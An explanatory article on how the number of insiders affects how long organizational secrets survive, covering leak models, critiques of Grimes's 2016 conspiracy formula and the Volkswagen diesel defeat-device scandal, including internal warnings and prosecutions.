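# Number of Insiders and the Survival of Organizational Secrets

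## What counts as an insider, a leak and an exposure

An organizational secret is information that people in a company, a government agency or a laboratory deliberately keep from outsiders. The common-sense view is that each additional person who learns such a secret makes it more likely to get out. The Correspondent, a news site, uses the example of a surprise party, where the more people know, the more likely it is that some uncle misses the message that it is a secret and gives it away.

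Secrets known to more people do not always come out sooner. Dozens of engineers at Volkswagen kept quiet about rigged diesel cars for nine years, while the much smaller group behind the Watergate burglary was found out quickly. Auditors and arms inspectors have long had reason to ask how well the number of people who know a secret predicts how long it will last. Regulators now have reason to ask too, if they want to know whether a company could train an advanced AI model without their noticing.

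The definition includes the word "deliberately" because forgetting to mention something is not secrecy, as the organization scholars Jana Costas and Christopher Grey point out in the introduction to *Secrecy at Work*. In the book, they distinguish formal secrecy, which rests on law and regulation, from informal secrecy, which rests on networks and trust, and from open secrecy, where people know something but do not discuss it. A company can sue an employee who sells its recipe but can hardly sue one who reports its fraud, so illicit schemes depend mostly on trust, fear and habit.

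### Who is an insider

In *Deep Secrecy*, a law review article on state secrets, Pozen (2010) sorted secrets by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. Nobody can count the people who know a secret without first deciding how much of it a person must know to be included.

An invented firm with 200 staff makes water filters that stop removing lead halfway through their advertised life. To hide this, the firm sends the certification laboratory fresh cartridges labelled as worn. Six people know the whole scheme: the managing director, the heads of testing, sales and finance, and two test engineers. Another 24 see part of it because they print the labels, pack the boxes or order more cartridges than the test plan needs, but nobody has told them why. Thirty more only suspect something, because they have heard a joke in the canteen or wondered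 about the locked test room. The remaining 140 suspect nothing.

From here on, an insider is a person inside or working for an organization who knows enough of a secret to reveal something damaging. The six are full-knowledge insiders, who know both what the firm is doing and that it is illicit. The 24 are partial-knowledge insiders, who see a fragment of the activity without knowing its purpose. They count because a packer can hand a journalist a roll of false labels without understanding what the labels are for. An order for too many cartridges is weaker evidence, so that clerk could reasonably be left out. The 30 who suspect have nothing to hand over, so they are not insiders.

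Outsiders who know that a secret exists, but not what it is, still matter because they can decide to look for it. An engineer who wonders what is in a locked room, for example, may find out and become an insider. Pozen, building on the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, calls this kind of secret shallow, and calls a secret deep when outsiders have no idea that anything is hidden from them.

The filter firm has six insiders on the narrowest count, 30 on the definition above, and 60 if people who suspect are included. A newspaper that used the common but poor method of counting the payroll would report 200. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosopher's critique of attempts to calculate how long conspiracies last, Hagen (2022) objects that the size of an institution does not even roughly indicate how many of its people know. A payroll count also depends on which institution the counter picks,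 because institutions sit inside larger ones, as NASA sits inside the US government.

An insider can be someone who knows of wrongdoing but took no part in it, as Hagen notes of Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed bad forensic science at the FBI's crime laboratory. An insider can also be someone who is not on the staff. Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, was a contractor.

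Many organizations deliberately create partial-knowledge insiders through compartmentalization, which means dividing work so that each person learns only what their task requires. IPWatchdog's *Who Needs to Know?* (2021) compares this to an assembly line, where the worker who mounts a wheel needs to know nothing about the rest of the car. Compartmentalization lets many people work on a secret that only a few understand, and it limits the damage any one leak can do.

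### Leaks that expose nothing

A leak occurs when someone passes secret information to an outsider, on purpose or by accident. An employee who complains to her manager has not leaked anything, although many whistleblowers start that way. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases, whistleblowers who did not use a formal hotline went most often to their direct supervisor (32% of cases).

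A secret is exposed when someone able to act on it learns it and believes it. A secret can leak without being exposed. The philosopher Brian Keeley rejected the theory that a US federal agency had a role in the Oklahoma City bombing partly because, he argued, at least one of the agency's local staff would have told the press, a lover or a relative. Hagen replied that nobody knows how many secrets of this kind people confide to those close to them, and that the people they tell may not tell anyone else.

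Public leaks can fail too. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that his employer was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but by Hagen's account not much came of it. Thomas Drake, an NSA employee, alerted Congress and then went to a newspaper reporter, and the government prosecuted him. His colleague Bill Binney also spoke out and faced heavy pressure to keep quiet. Snowden's disclosures succeeded where theirs had failed because he brought proof. Hagen similarly doubts that in Watergate the revelations of the informant known as Deep Throat would have been enough without President Nixon's own tape recordings.

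The boundary between a leak and an exposure is not perfectly sharp, since some people surely believed Klein in 2006. But the examples show that to end a secret, a leak mainly needs evidence that survives a denial and a source the organization cannot easily discredit.

Exposure can also happen without a leak. A rival of the filter firm could buy forty cartridges in a shop, run water through them for six months and measure the lead.

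### Four ways a secret ends

- Deliberate disclosure: Snowden gives the public proof of the NSA's surveillance.
- Accident: an employee sends an email to the wrong Janet, to borrow The Correspondent's example.
- Outside detection: the rival tests the filters.
- Collapse or confession: a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money runs out of new investors, and its organizer admits everything.

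Fraud research gives a rough idea of how common each is. In the ACFE cases, 43% of detections began with a tip, 15% with internal audit, 13% with management review, and 4% with the employer finding the fraud by accident. External audit and notification by law enforcement each started 2%, and confession 1%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips started about a quarter of all detections.

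These figures should be read with care because the employer is the victim in the ACFE study, so a clerk who reports a colleague's theft is helping the company, unlike a packer who exposes the filter firm. In both situations, though, partial knowledge is often enough to start an investigation. In 51% of the ACFE cases a single person committed the fraud, so any tip about those frauds had to come from someone outside the scheme, such as a colleague who had seen part of it or a customer with a strange invoice.

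*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) is the better guide to frauds in which the company itself keeps the secret. Employees revealed 19% of the frauds studied, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, 6%. Employees may have tipped off some of the journalists and regulators, so 19% could understate insiders' role. Even so, employees were a minority among the wide range of people who exposed these frauds. Counting insiders helps to predict leaks but is much less useful for predicting when a rival or a regulator will run a test.

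### The simplest model

The leak rate, written p, is the chance per year that one insider leaks. Suppose that p is 1%, a figure chosen only because it makes the arithmetic easy. The chance that one insider stays silent for t years is exp(−pt), where exp(x) stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Over three years that comes to 97%. For a secret to go unleaked, every insider must stay silent, so with N insiders the chance is that figure multiplied by itself N times, or exp(−Npt). The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

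chance of at least one leak = 1 − exp(−Npt)

Each insider has only about a 1% chance of leaking per year. With 10 insiders, Npt is 10 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.3, and the chance of a leak within three years is 26%. With 100 insiders, Npt is 3, and the chance is 95%.

N and t enter the formula only as a product, person-years, which is the number of insiders multiplied by the years each kept the secret. At a leak rate of 1%, ten people over thirty years and a hundred people over three years both make 300 person-years, which gives a 95% chance of at least one leak. The chance reaches 50% at about 69 person-years, which is almost seven years for ten insiders and a little over eight months for a hundred.

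The process is also memoryless, meaning that a secret that has held for nine years is as likely to leak in its tenth year as it was in its first, provided that the number of insiders has not changed. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* explicitly states this property for a closely related model. Grimes (2016) published a slightly different version of the formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* and fitted it to three real scandals.

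For the filter firm, the choice of whom to count now has a price:

| Who counts | N | Chance of a leak in three years, at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People who know the whole scheme | 6 | 16% |
| Those who hold a fragment as well | 30 | 59% |
| Those who merely suspect as well | 60 | 83% |
| Everyone on the payroll | 200 | over 99% |

The firm is the same in every row. Anyone who quotes such a probability without saying whom they counted as insiders omits the most important information.

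### Three assumptions

The formula assumes that everyone has the same leak rate, that people act independently, and that one leak is enough to end the secret, but none of these assumptions fits real organizations well.

The assumption of equal leak rates is the least plausible. Pozen imagines a plot by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Intelligence officers are good at concealment by temperament and training. Adding a few Justice Department lawyers, whose main job is to enforce the law, may completely change the plot's chance of staying secret, though it barely changes the number of insiders. Grimes also accepts that p probably varies a good deal between conspiracies, depending on how invested their members are.

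If insiders have different leak rates and those rates are known, their sum replaces Np. Suppose nine insiders each have a rate of 0.1% a year, and the tenth, who has a moral objection or a grudge, has a rate of 10%. The chance of a leak within three years is 28%, close to the 26% for ten people at 1% each. Without the tenth person, it is under 3%. Almost all the risk comes from one employee, who can't be identified from a head count.

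Insiders don't always act independently, and this can make a secret either safer or less safe. Witnesses may hold back because each expects another to speak, a tendency called diffusion of responsibility. In the extreme case, a hundred insiders who always act together, all silent or all talking, behave like a single person, and the three-year chance of a leak drops from 95% to 3%. But Pozen points out that as the circle of insiders grows, people who each lack the full picture can compare notes and work out what none of them was told. A larger group also exchanges more messages, from which an outsider can draw conclusions.

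Grimes explicitly assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret, but Klein's experience in 2006 counts against this. Suppose that outsiders believe each leak with probability q, and that belief in one leak does not depend on belief in another. The chance that a leak leads to exposure within t years is then 1 − exp(−Npqt). Independence is doubtful when insiders know only fragments, because a fragment that proves nothing alone may prove a great deal when combined with another. Divided knowledge of that kind needs a separate formula. Where independence does hold, reducing q lowers the chance of exposure as much as reducing N by the same proportion, so a hundred insiders who are believed one time in ten pose the same risk as ten who are always believed.

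## A formula for leaks, fitted to three scandals

The 1% leak rate in the filter firm's arithmetic was made up. In January 2016 David Robert Grimes, a physicist working in cancer research at Oxford, tried to estimate a real one from three American scandals. He often heard from people who believed that scientists were covering something up, according to *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), the University of Oxford's press release for his paper. He assumed that the cover-ups existed, rather than dismissing the claims, and asked how long they could last.

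His best-known answer was that a faked moon landing would have come out in less than four years. The press loved it, and a speaker on BBC Radio 4 even used the paper to argue for the resurrection of Christ, reasoning that so many witnesses could not have hidden the truth for two thousand years. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) tells that story while attacking the paper's statistics, and much of the attack is fair. But both admirers and critics have paid little attention to what the numbers imply for small groups. The paper gives no reason to expect a group of fifty to leak a secret any time soon.

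### The equations

Grimes used two equations:

L = 1 − exp(−φt)

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the chance that a secret has leaked within t years, and φ (phi) is the expected number of leaks per year. The chance that all N insiders stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^N, and φ is 1 minus that chance. As long as Np is small, φ is almost exactly Np, and the result matches the simple model.

He then let the number of insiders change over time. A deception that needs constant work, such as suppressing a cure for cancer, keeps the same number of people busy throughout, so N stays at its starting value, N₀. A single event needs no new recruits, and the people who know about it gradually die. For that case he borrowed the Gompertz curve, a standard description of human mortality:

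N(t) = N₀ × exp[(α/β) × (1 − exp(β(t + a)))]

Here a is the insiders' average age at the time of the event, α is 0.0001, and β is 0.085, so the risk of death doubles about every eight years. Of 5,000 people with an average age of 40, about 3,300 are still alive 29 years later.

The remaining possibility is a group that loses members fast, through infighting or murder. If half are gone after h years, then

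N(t) = N₀ × exp(−λt), with λ = ln 2 / h

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. Grimes did not think this case realistic, because the survivors would panic. He suggested that each survivor's leak rate might rise as fast as the group shrinks. Half as many people would then each be twice as likely to leak, and the plotters would gain nothing. Natural deaths may not help them much either, since, as Robbins points out, lost papers have a way of turning up in attics.

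### Three scandals and one rule

The formula can't be used without a value for p. To get one, Grimes looked for exposed secrets for which he could find both a duration and an estimate of the number of people involved.

PRISM was part of the NSA surveillance that Snowden exposed in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, the US Public Health Service observed African-American men in Alabama who had syphilis. Its doctors hid the diagnosis from the men and withheld penicillin after it proved to be a cure in the 1940s. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, exposed the study in 1972. At the FBI, Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound forensic tests before the scandal broke in 1998. Official reviewers later found that at least 26 of the laboratory's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony.

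A headcount and a duration do not give a leak rate by themselves. Grimes needed one more assumption, and he chose this one: on the day each secret came out, the chance that it would have failed by then was at least one half. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives

p ≥ 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

For PRISM, t is 6 years and N is 30,000 people. Dividing 0.693 by 6 gives a φ of 0.1155, so in any one year the chance that all 30,000 people stay silent is 0.8845. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is the 30,000th root of that number, which is 0.99999591. Subtracting this from 1 gives a p of 0.00000409, or about four in a million.

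| Scandal | People counted | Years | Person-years | Leak rate p, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 180,000 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 167,500 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 2.45 in 10,000 |

The FBI rate is 60 times the PRISM rate. Both secrets lasted six years by Grimes's count, so the whole difference comes from dividing by 500 people instead of 30,000. The calculation does not take into account whether FBI staff are more talkative than NSA staff.

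The result therefore depends almost entirely on the headcounts, which are poor. The 30,000 is the entire staff of the NSA. The 6,700 is the modern officer strength of the whole Public Health Service, although one small division ran the Tuskegee study. The 500 is a modern estimate of the FBI's forensic staff. Robbins objects that the true number for PRISM could have been in the hundreds or even the tens, and that data like these would let someone put the points almost anywhere on the chart. At a leak rate of four in a million a year, an insider would keep a secret for 244,000 years on average, which Robbins finds implausible given how much people gossip.

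Choosing the durations also took some judgement. The FBI laboratory opened in 1932, and counting from then would give 66 years and a rate of about 21 in a million. Grimes counted from 1992, when Whitehurst's letters began, because the bureau may not have known before then that anything was wrong.

The one-half rule deserves more suspicion than it has received, because each scandal came out only once and nobody can tell from one exposure whether it came early or late. If Snowden's leak had only a one-in-ten chance of happening within six years, the PRISM rate falls to about 0.6 in a million, a seventh of the published figure.

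### How many people can keep a secret

Grimes applied his lowest leak rate to four popular conspiracy theories and calculated when the chance of a leak would pass 95%. For the moon landing he took NASA's peak employment, 411,000 people, and got 3.68 years. A climate hoax involving 405,000 members and staff of scientific bodies would last 3.70 years, and one involving only the 29,083 published climate scientists would last 26.77 years. Drug companies with 714,000 employees could hide a cancer cure for 3.17 years. The 22,000 people at the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could hide the dangers of vaccines for 34.78 years, or 3.15 years if the drug companies were also involved.

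He also calculated how many people can share a secret before the chance of a leak reaches 5%. The middle column below gives his limits. (One of his tables has 2,531 for five years, but his text and the formula both give 2,521.) The last column, calculated from the same formula and leak rate, gives the time by which half of all groups that size would have leaked.

| Years the secret must last | Most people, for a 5% chance of a leak | Median survival for a group that size |
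|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,521 | 68 years |
| 10 | 1,257 | 135 years |
| 100 | 125 | about 1,360 years |

By the formula, 95% of plots with 2,521 members would survive five years, and half would survive 68 years. The University of Oxford, however, told journalists that for a plot to last five years "the maximum was 2521 people", which sounds as if a larger plot would collapse sooner. At Grimes's preferred leak rate, a group of 1,000 has a median survival of about 170 years, although he wrote in his abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable".

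### The curve that went down

Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016) pointed out an error in one of the paper's charts in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. The chart plotted the chance that a secret had leaked by a given year, for 5,000 people with a leak rate of five in a million. The curve rose when the number of insiders stayed constant, but it rose and then fell when they died off. nmrqip explained that the fall is impossible because the chance that something has already happened cannot go down.

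The first equation holds only if φ is constant. Grimes had put a changing φ into it, and so treated the group as if it had always been as small as it was at the end. Suppose that half the 5,000 insiders disappear every ten years. After a decade 2,500 are left, and his equation gives the answer for 2,500 people over the full ten years, a 12% chance of a leak. It ignores everyone who was still in the group in year three and could have talked then. The right method is to add up the risk year by year, or in the language of calculus to integrate it:

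L = 1 − exp(−∫φ(s) ds), taken from 0 to t

That gives 16% after ten years. The gap is much wider after fifty years, when the faulty curve has fallen back to 4% and the correct one has levelled off at 29%.

Grimes replied to the comment within an hour and a half and agreed. In *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published that March, he replaced the equations with their integral forms and withdrew the formula for the year of greatest risk, since the curves no longer had a peak. He also changed the limit on group size for a single event, with insiders aged 40 on average, from about 650 people to about 1,328. The 650 applied to the insiders' whole lives, while the 1,328 applies only to the first ten years. Over whole lives, the corrected formula reduces the limit to about 380.

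Grimes's conclusions survived because all the results he relied on assumed a constant number of insiders. Chris Bauch, who had handled the paper for the journal, made this point in nmrqip's thread and added that the mistake had favoured the plotters anyway. Robbins replied there that an error of this size should have changed something, and argued that it had not because Grimes had tested the model only over periods too short for anyone to die. The economist Richard Tol noted that the correct method had been in print since 1972, so anything new in the paper had to be in its data, which consisted of three points. Bauch answered this kind of criticism by saying that no one had estimated p before, and the paper provided three estimates. That is true, but being first is a low standard for a figure that journalists went on to use against the moon-landing hoax theory.

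### A yearly rate that stops at one

The correction left another error in place. Grimes's first equation should use the expected number of leaks per year, but it uses φ, which the second equation defines as the probability of at least one leak in a year. Unlike a probability, the expected number can exceed 1. If 411,000 people each leak at a rate of 4.09 in a million per year, the expected number is 1.68 leaks a year, but φ is 0.81.

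Because φ is always below 1, the chance of a leak within a year can never pass 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret, and it takes at least three years to reach 95%. All the times he gave for plots with hundreds of thousands of members fall between 3.15 and 3.70 years because they are close to that three-year minimum. Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch sceptics' site, pointed out the problem within a week of the formula's publication and said the exponent should contain N times the leak rate. With that change, very large groups would leak much sooner. The chance of a leak would reach 95% in 1.8 years for the faked moon landing and in just over one year for the hidden cancer cure.

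Grimes restated the model in 2021 in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, keeping the capped rate but putting the integral in the right place. He also added a growing group of researchers to a fixed number of people. The group grows at a rate fitted to the weekly count of COVID-19 publications, starting from 383. Because he switched from years to weeks, the leak rate of four in a million per year became 7.69 in a hundred million per week.

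The formula gives very different answers here when time is measured in weeks and when it is measured in years, though the unit should make no difference. In the 2021 paper, 886,640 drug-company employees reach a 95% chance of a leak in 45 weeks. With the yearly version of the formula, the same group takes about 3.1 years. The chance of a leak in any one week is small even for a group this large, so the ceiling hardly matters in the weekly version, and the result is close to the 44 weeks that the simple model gives. For small groups, the ceiling makes almost no difference in either version.

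### Hagen's objections

Errors in the algebra can be corrected, but most of Hagen's objections would remain, because they are about what the numbers represent.

Much depends on the headcounts. Hagen sees no reason why more than a few hundred people at NASA could have given away a faked landing, a thousandth of the number Grimes used. For scientific frauds, Grimes had defended large headcounts, and did so again in 2021, by arguing that other researchers check claims against data, so a few cheats would have to bring in the whole field or be caught. Hagen doubts that the checking works so well. If a few scientists at one drug company found a cure for cancer and their managers hid it, staff at seven rival companies would have nothing to check.

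Grimes counted the whole payroll for both PRISM and the supposed moon-landing hoax, and the two errors can cancel out. If only 1% of the NSA's staff, 300 people, knew about PRISM, the leak rate per person is a hundred times higher. If 1% of NASA's staff, 4,110 people, knew about the hoax, the chance of a leak still reaches 95% after 3.68 years. The result changes if the hoax needed a smaller share of the staff than PRISM did. With 300 people in each secret, the hoax would have lasted about 26 years before the chance of a leak reached 95%. A leak rate based on a payroll should not be multiplied by a count of people who really knew, because that would give 300 hoaxers about 2,400 years.

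One leak may not be enough to expose a secret, as Klein's experience at AT&T showed, and Hagen finds the same pattern in the other two scandals. Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. A group that included Bill Jenkins, a Black employee of the Public Health Service, sent an editorial about it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and nothing happened. Whitehurst lost his job after going to the Justice Department and was vindicated about ten years later.

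This objection changes the meaning of p more than it changes the results. Grimes fitted his formula to the dates when the secrets were exposed, so failed leaks never entered the calculation. His p is therefore closer to the leak rate multiplied by the chance that people believe a leak, which the simple model calls pq. That product is the right thing to measure for predicting when a similar secret will be exposed, but similarity is hard to establish because few insiders could copy what Snowden did.

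Tuskegee is the oddest of the three cases because it was probably not a secret. The doctors deceived their patients, but for decades they published their findings in medical journals, where any physician could read them. When the press eventually took an interest, the Public Health Service could not deny what its own staff had published. Hagen makes a strong argument that such a case is little guide to plots whose members write nothing down.

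Hagen also objects to the 25 years. Grimes counted from 1947, when penicillin was available and the study, in his view, became unethical. But the doctors had lied to the men since 1932, and the leak rate should reflect how long people kept the secret, whether or not the study was unethical the whole time. Counting from 1932 gives 40 years and a leak rate of 2.6 in a million. That would have been the lowest of the three rates, and using it would have raised the predicted life of a faked moon landing from 3.68 years to about four and a half.

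So the arithmetic is hardly affected. But Hagen goes too far in concluding that, if 6,700 people could keep quiet for 40 years, no calculation can justify dismissing a theory about a plot of similar size and age. By Grimes's own formula, at a leak rate of four in a million per person per year, about one group in three with 6,700 members would keep its secret for 40 years. One such case is therefore unsurprising, and it does not make another likely. Hagen accepts that a larger conspiracy is more prone to exposure if everything else is equal, but doubts that everything else ever is.

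Grimes could study only secrets that had come out, an objection that has no good answer. He admitted that this might make his leak rate too high, but thought his inflated headcounts more than offset it. They may well do so for PRISM, but Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, is not persuaded that they do in general, because the people behind a surviving secret may have picked their members more carefully or threatened them more harshly than the NSA did, and nobody can sample them to find out.

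Ross also questions the assumption that an insider is as likely to leak in the twentieth year as in the first. Someone who has kept quiet for nineteen years has shown that they are the sort of person who keeps secrets. If that is right, the risk of a leak is greatest early on and old secrets are safer than the formula implies, which is another reason to distrust any estimate in the hundreds of years.

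### Fifty insiders

Grimes deliberately overstated his headcounts. Dividing by too many people makes the leak rate, p, too small, and he wanted it so low that no believer could accuse him of rigging the calculation. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, also describes the overestimate as a deliberate choice to give the plotters their best case. Four in a million, the figure targeted by Robbins's joke about gossip, is therefore meant as a lower bound. Grimes wrote that the rate for most conspiracies is probably much higher, given how fast even a fairly small one like Watergate came out.

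A lower bound on each person's leak rate is the right choice for arguing against very large plots. If 411,000 almost perfectly discreet people cannot keep a secret, the same number of ordinary people cannot either. The lower bound doesn't show whether a small group could keep one, because a few almost perfectly discreet people hardly ever leak. Using the formula with the PRISM rate, Ross calculated that a secret shared by 100 people would have a 4% chance of exposure in a century, and that the chance would take 7,327 years to reach 95%.

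For 50 insiders, the lowest and highest of the three published rates give these figures:

| Leak rate | Chance of a leak within ten years | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 4.09 in a million | 0.2% | about 3,400 years |
| FBI forensics, 2.45 in 10,000 | 11% | 57 years |

Even at the higher rate, most groups of 50 would keep their secret for longer than a working life. The paper is therefore evidence against the claim that a few dozen people cannot keep quiet.

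But it does not prove that they can, because the FBI headcount is inflated too. If only the 28 hair analysts knew the secret, the leak rate rises to 0.44% a year, and the median survival for 50 insiders drops from 57 years to about three and a half. The expected survival for such a group could be three years or three thousand, depending on how many people actually knew the secrets in these three scandals, and Grimes had no way of finding that out.

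## Volkswagen: dozens of engineers and nine years of secrecy

Grimes had to guess how many people knew about each of the three scandals he studied. For Volkswagen (VW), the German carmaker, there is a count of the people who knew, because prosecutors in two countries have spent more than ten years identifying them.

In 2006 engineers at VW and its subsidiary Audi began work on new diesel engines for the United States, where VW wanted to sell far more cars. The engineers could not build a diesel that met the strict US limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and still appealed to buyers, so they wrote software to cheat the official emissions test.

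That test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car drives through a published sequence of speeds. When the software recognised the sequence, it ran the emissions controls at full strength. On the road it turned them down, and NOx rose to as much as 40 times the limit. US law calls such software a defeat device. In the US, VW sold about 585,000 cars with defeat devices under the VW, Audi and Porsche names. Some 11 million of its cars worldwide had software with two modes.

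The best evidence on who knew is the plea agreement that VW signed with the US Department of Justice in January 2017. VW admitted the facts in it, so they are better established than the accusations against individuals, many of whom no court has yet judged. But according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, those facts draw heavily on an investigation that VW commissioned from the law firm Jones Day. VW promised to publish a summary of the results but then decided not to.

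### From "a couple of software engineers" to more than 40 people

Three weeks after the scandal broke in September 2015, the head of VW's US business, Michael Horn, blamed "a couple of software engineers" in testimony to a Congressional committee. About a week later, *"Dozens" of managers implicated in Volkswagen scandal* (Smith, 2015) cited a report by the German magazine Der Spiegel, whose sources inside VW spoke of "at least 30 people" and thought the final number might be higher. By February 2018, prosecutors in the US and Germany had identified more than 40, according to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. They worked in at least four cities, for three brands (VW, Audi and Porsche) and for the parts supplier Robert Bosch.

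Forty may still be too low. At that time prosecutors in Braunschweig, near VW's headquarters in Wolfsburg, were investigating 39 people for fraud, and prosecutors in Munich were investigating another 13 at Audi. If no one was on both lists, there were 52 suspects, though some may have known nothing.

The count of insiders should also include contractors. In its plea agreement, VW admitted that employees of a "Company A" had helped design the software. The agreement described Company A as a Berlin engineering firm that was half-owned by VW and had VW as its largest customer, which fits IAV. The Justice Department charged IAV in December 2018 with helping to design, test and install the cheating software, and the firm agreed to pay a $35 million penalty. The number of IAV employees who knew is not public.

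VW had about 600,000 employees, so a payroll count like those Grimes used would have overestimated the number of insiders by a factor of roughly 15,000. Even counting only the 10,000 people in the VW brand's development department would have given a figure far too high.

More people knew the secret than were charged. The US Department of Justice's press release *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (January 2017) announced charges against six executives and employees, including two former heads of engine development. The department's case summary, *United States v. Volkswagen*, brings the total to nine with the engineer James Liang, the Audi manager Giovanni Pamio and VW's former chief executive Martin Winterkorn. A judge in Detroit sentenced Liang to 40 months in prison and Oliver Schmidt, who had dealt with US regulators for VW, to seven years. Most of the others stayed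 in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the US.

After almost four years of hearings, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former VW managers of fraud in May 2025. It sentenced two to prison and gave the other two suspended sentences. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* (November 2026), the four see themselves as scapegoats and have appealed, so the verdict is not final. Winterkorn, who denies criminal responsibility, went on trial in September 2024, but the court has provisionally halted his case because he is unfit to stand trial.

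Two more trials opened in November 2025 and April 2026. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* reported that a fourth began in November 2026 with three defendants, after prosecutors had dropped the cases against eight others in return for payments. The fifth and last opened on 24 November with six defendants and is scheduled to run until December 2028. The Braunschweig cases have involved at least 23 people, not counting those in the November 2025 and April 2026 trials, for which the newspaper gives no numbers.

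### Warnings inside the company

VW's insiders did not all go along quietly. Some objected, repeatedly and in writing, over seven years.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | A VW engineer emailed colleagues that the software VW had borrowed from Audi was "pure" test-cheating and unfit for the US in that form | A supervisor let the team use a defeat device anyway |
| Autumn 2006 | Junior engineers objected, with their supervisors' support | The head of engine development approved it and told the meeting, in effect, not to get caught |
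| October 2007 | The emissions team argued over the project at a heated meeting | The next head of engine development told the team to proceed |
| 2008 | Audi staff called the software "highly problematic" in January and "indefensible" in July | Audi went ahead |
| July 2012 | Engineers explained the software to two senior managers, because they suspected it was damaging exhaust parts | Both managers told them to destroy the document they had used |
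| 2012–13 | Engineers questioned an upgrade that would detect tests more reliably | The head of engine development approved it in April 2013 |
| Late 2013 | An Audi certification manager's worries led to a presentation for a member of Audi's brand board | The engineer who sent it advised everyone to delete it |

VW admitted the events at its own brand in the plea agreement. The two Audi entries are allegations by US prosecutors, which ProPublica reported.

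The trouble in 2012 came from a fault in the software, which seemed to be keeping cars in test mode on the road and putting more strain on the exhaust system than it could take. The engineers changed the software so that every car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. To improve detection, they added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. VW then installed the new version in older cars during a recall and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement. The fault might have exposed the cheating, but the repair made it harder to detect and brought at least two more senior managers into the secret.

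The group of insiders also changed as people joined and left. Prosecutors say that all four men who ran engine development for the VW brand between 2006 and 2015 knew of the software. One left the post in 2007 and another in 2011. The third joined VW in October 2011 and had learned the whole story by July 2012. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Audi engineers explained the software in 2011 to engineers at Porsche, who wanted to use Audi's diesel engine in a sport utility vehicle. New people usually learned the secret because their jobs required it, and those who had left could have revealed it without risking their posts.

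Suppliers also had chances to expose the secret. The newspaper Bild am Sonntag reported in September 2015 that Bosch had warned VW in 2007 not to use its software illegally. If so, Bosch warned its customer and not a regulator.

There is no public sign that any insider told an outsider before the independent road tests of 2014. VW has admitted that US regulators first heard of the software from an employee in August 2015. An engineer may have confided in a spouse or a friend without Jones Day learning of it. A tip to the regulators is much less likely to have gone unnoticed, because they spent more than a year asking VW questions that it would have answered.

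If 40 people had known from May 2006 until the road tests, they would have kept the secret for a combined 310 or so person-years. At the invented rate of 1% per person per year, the chance of a leak would have been 96%. But many of them learned the secret late, and the dates when they learned it are often doubtful. Schmidt said that he had learned of the cheating only in June 2015, though he admitted suspecting it in 2013. Late that year he saw a presentation about Audi's software and asked its authors to remove "us" from the cover page, because VW could be in "considerable difficulties" if the authorities got hold of it.

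### Three cars on the road

The people who exposed the gap had no inside information. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars in normal driving. The researchers tested three cars on the road with portable equipment. A BMW X5 had acceptable emissions, but a VW Jetta and a VW Passat, which passed the laboratory test, emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

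On a real road the speeds do not follow the published sequence, so the software kept the emissions controls turned down, as its designers intended. The equipment recorded what came out of the exhaust, so nobody had to find or understand the software. The filter firm's rival used the same method.

VW had been selling the cars since the 2009 model year, and anyone with the equipment could have made the same measurement years earlier. The secret lasted partly because the insiders kept quiet and partly because official testing took place only in the laboratory. If regulators had added even a few road tests, they might have found the problem in the first year of sales, regardless of how many insiders there were.

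The measurements showed high emissions but not their cause. A faulty part or an unusual driving style might have raised them, and VW exploited that uncertainty.

### Seventeen months of questions

The researchers presented their results in March 2014. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), began asking VW for an explanation, and VW's engine department set up a task force to prepare answers. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate.

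In April 2014 the task force told Bernd Gottweis, a quality supervisor, how much VW might be fined per car. In May Gottweis wrote a memo predicting that the authorities would look for a defeat device, and his department head put it in Winterkorn's weekend reading. Winterkorn admits receiving it but does not recall whether he read it.

In October VW staff told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the results. VW also promised a software fix, but CARB tested the repaired cars in early 2015 and found that they still exceeded the limit on the road. Audi employees had more success when they assured CARB on 24 March 2015 that the company's larger 3.0-litre diesels did not have the same problem. CARB approved the new models the next day.

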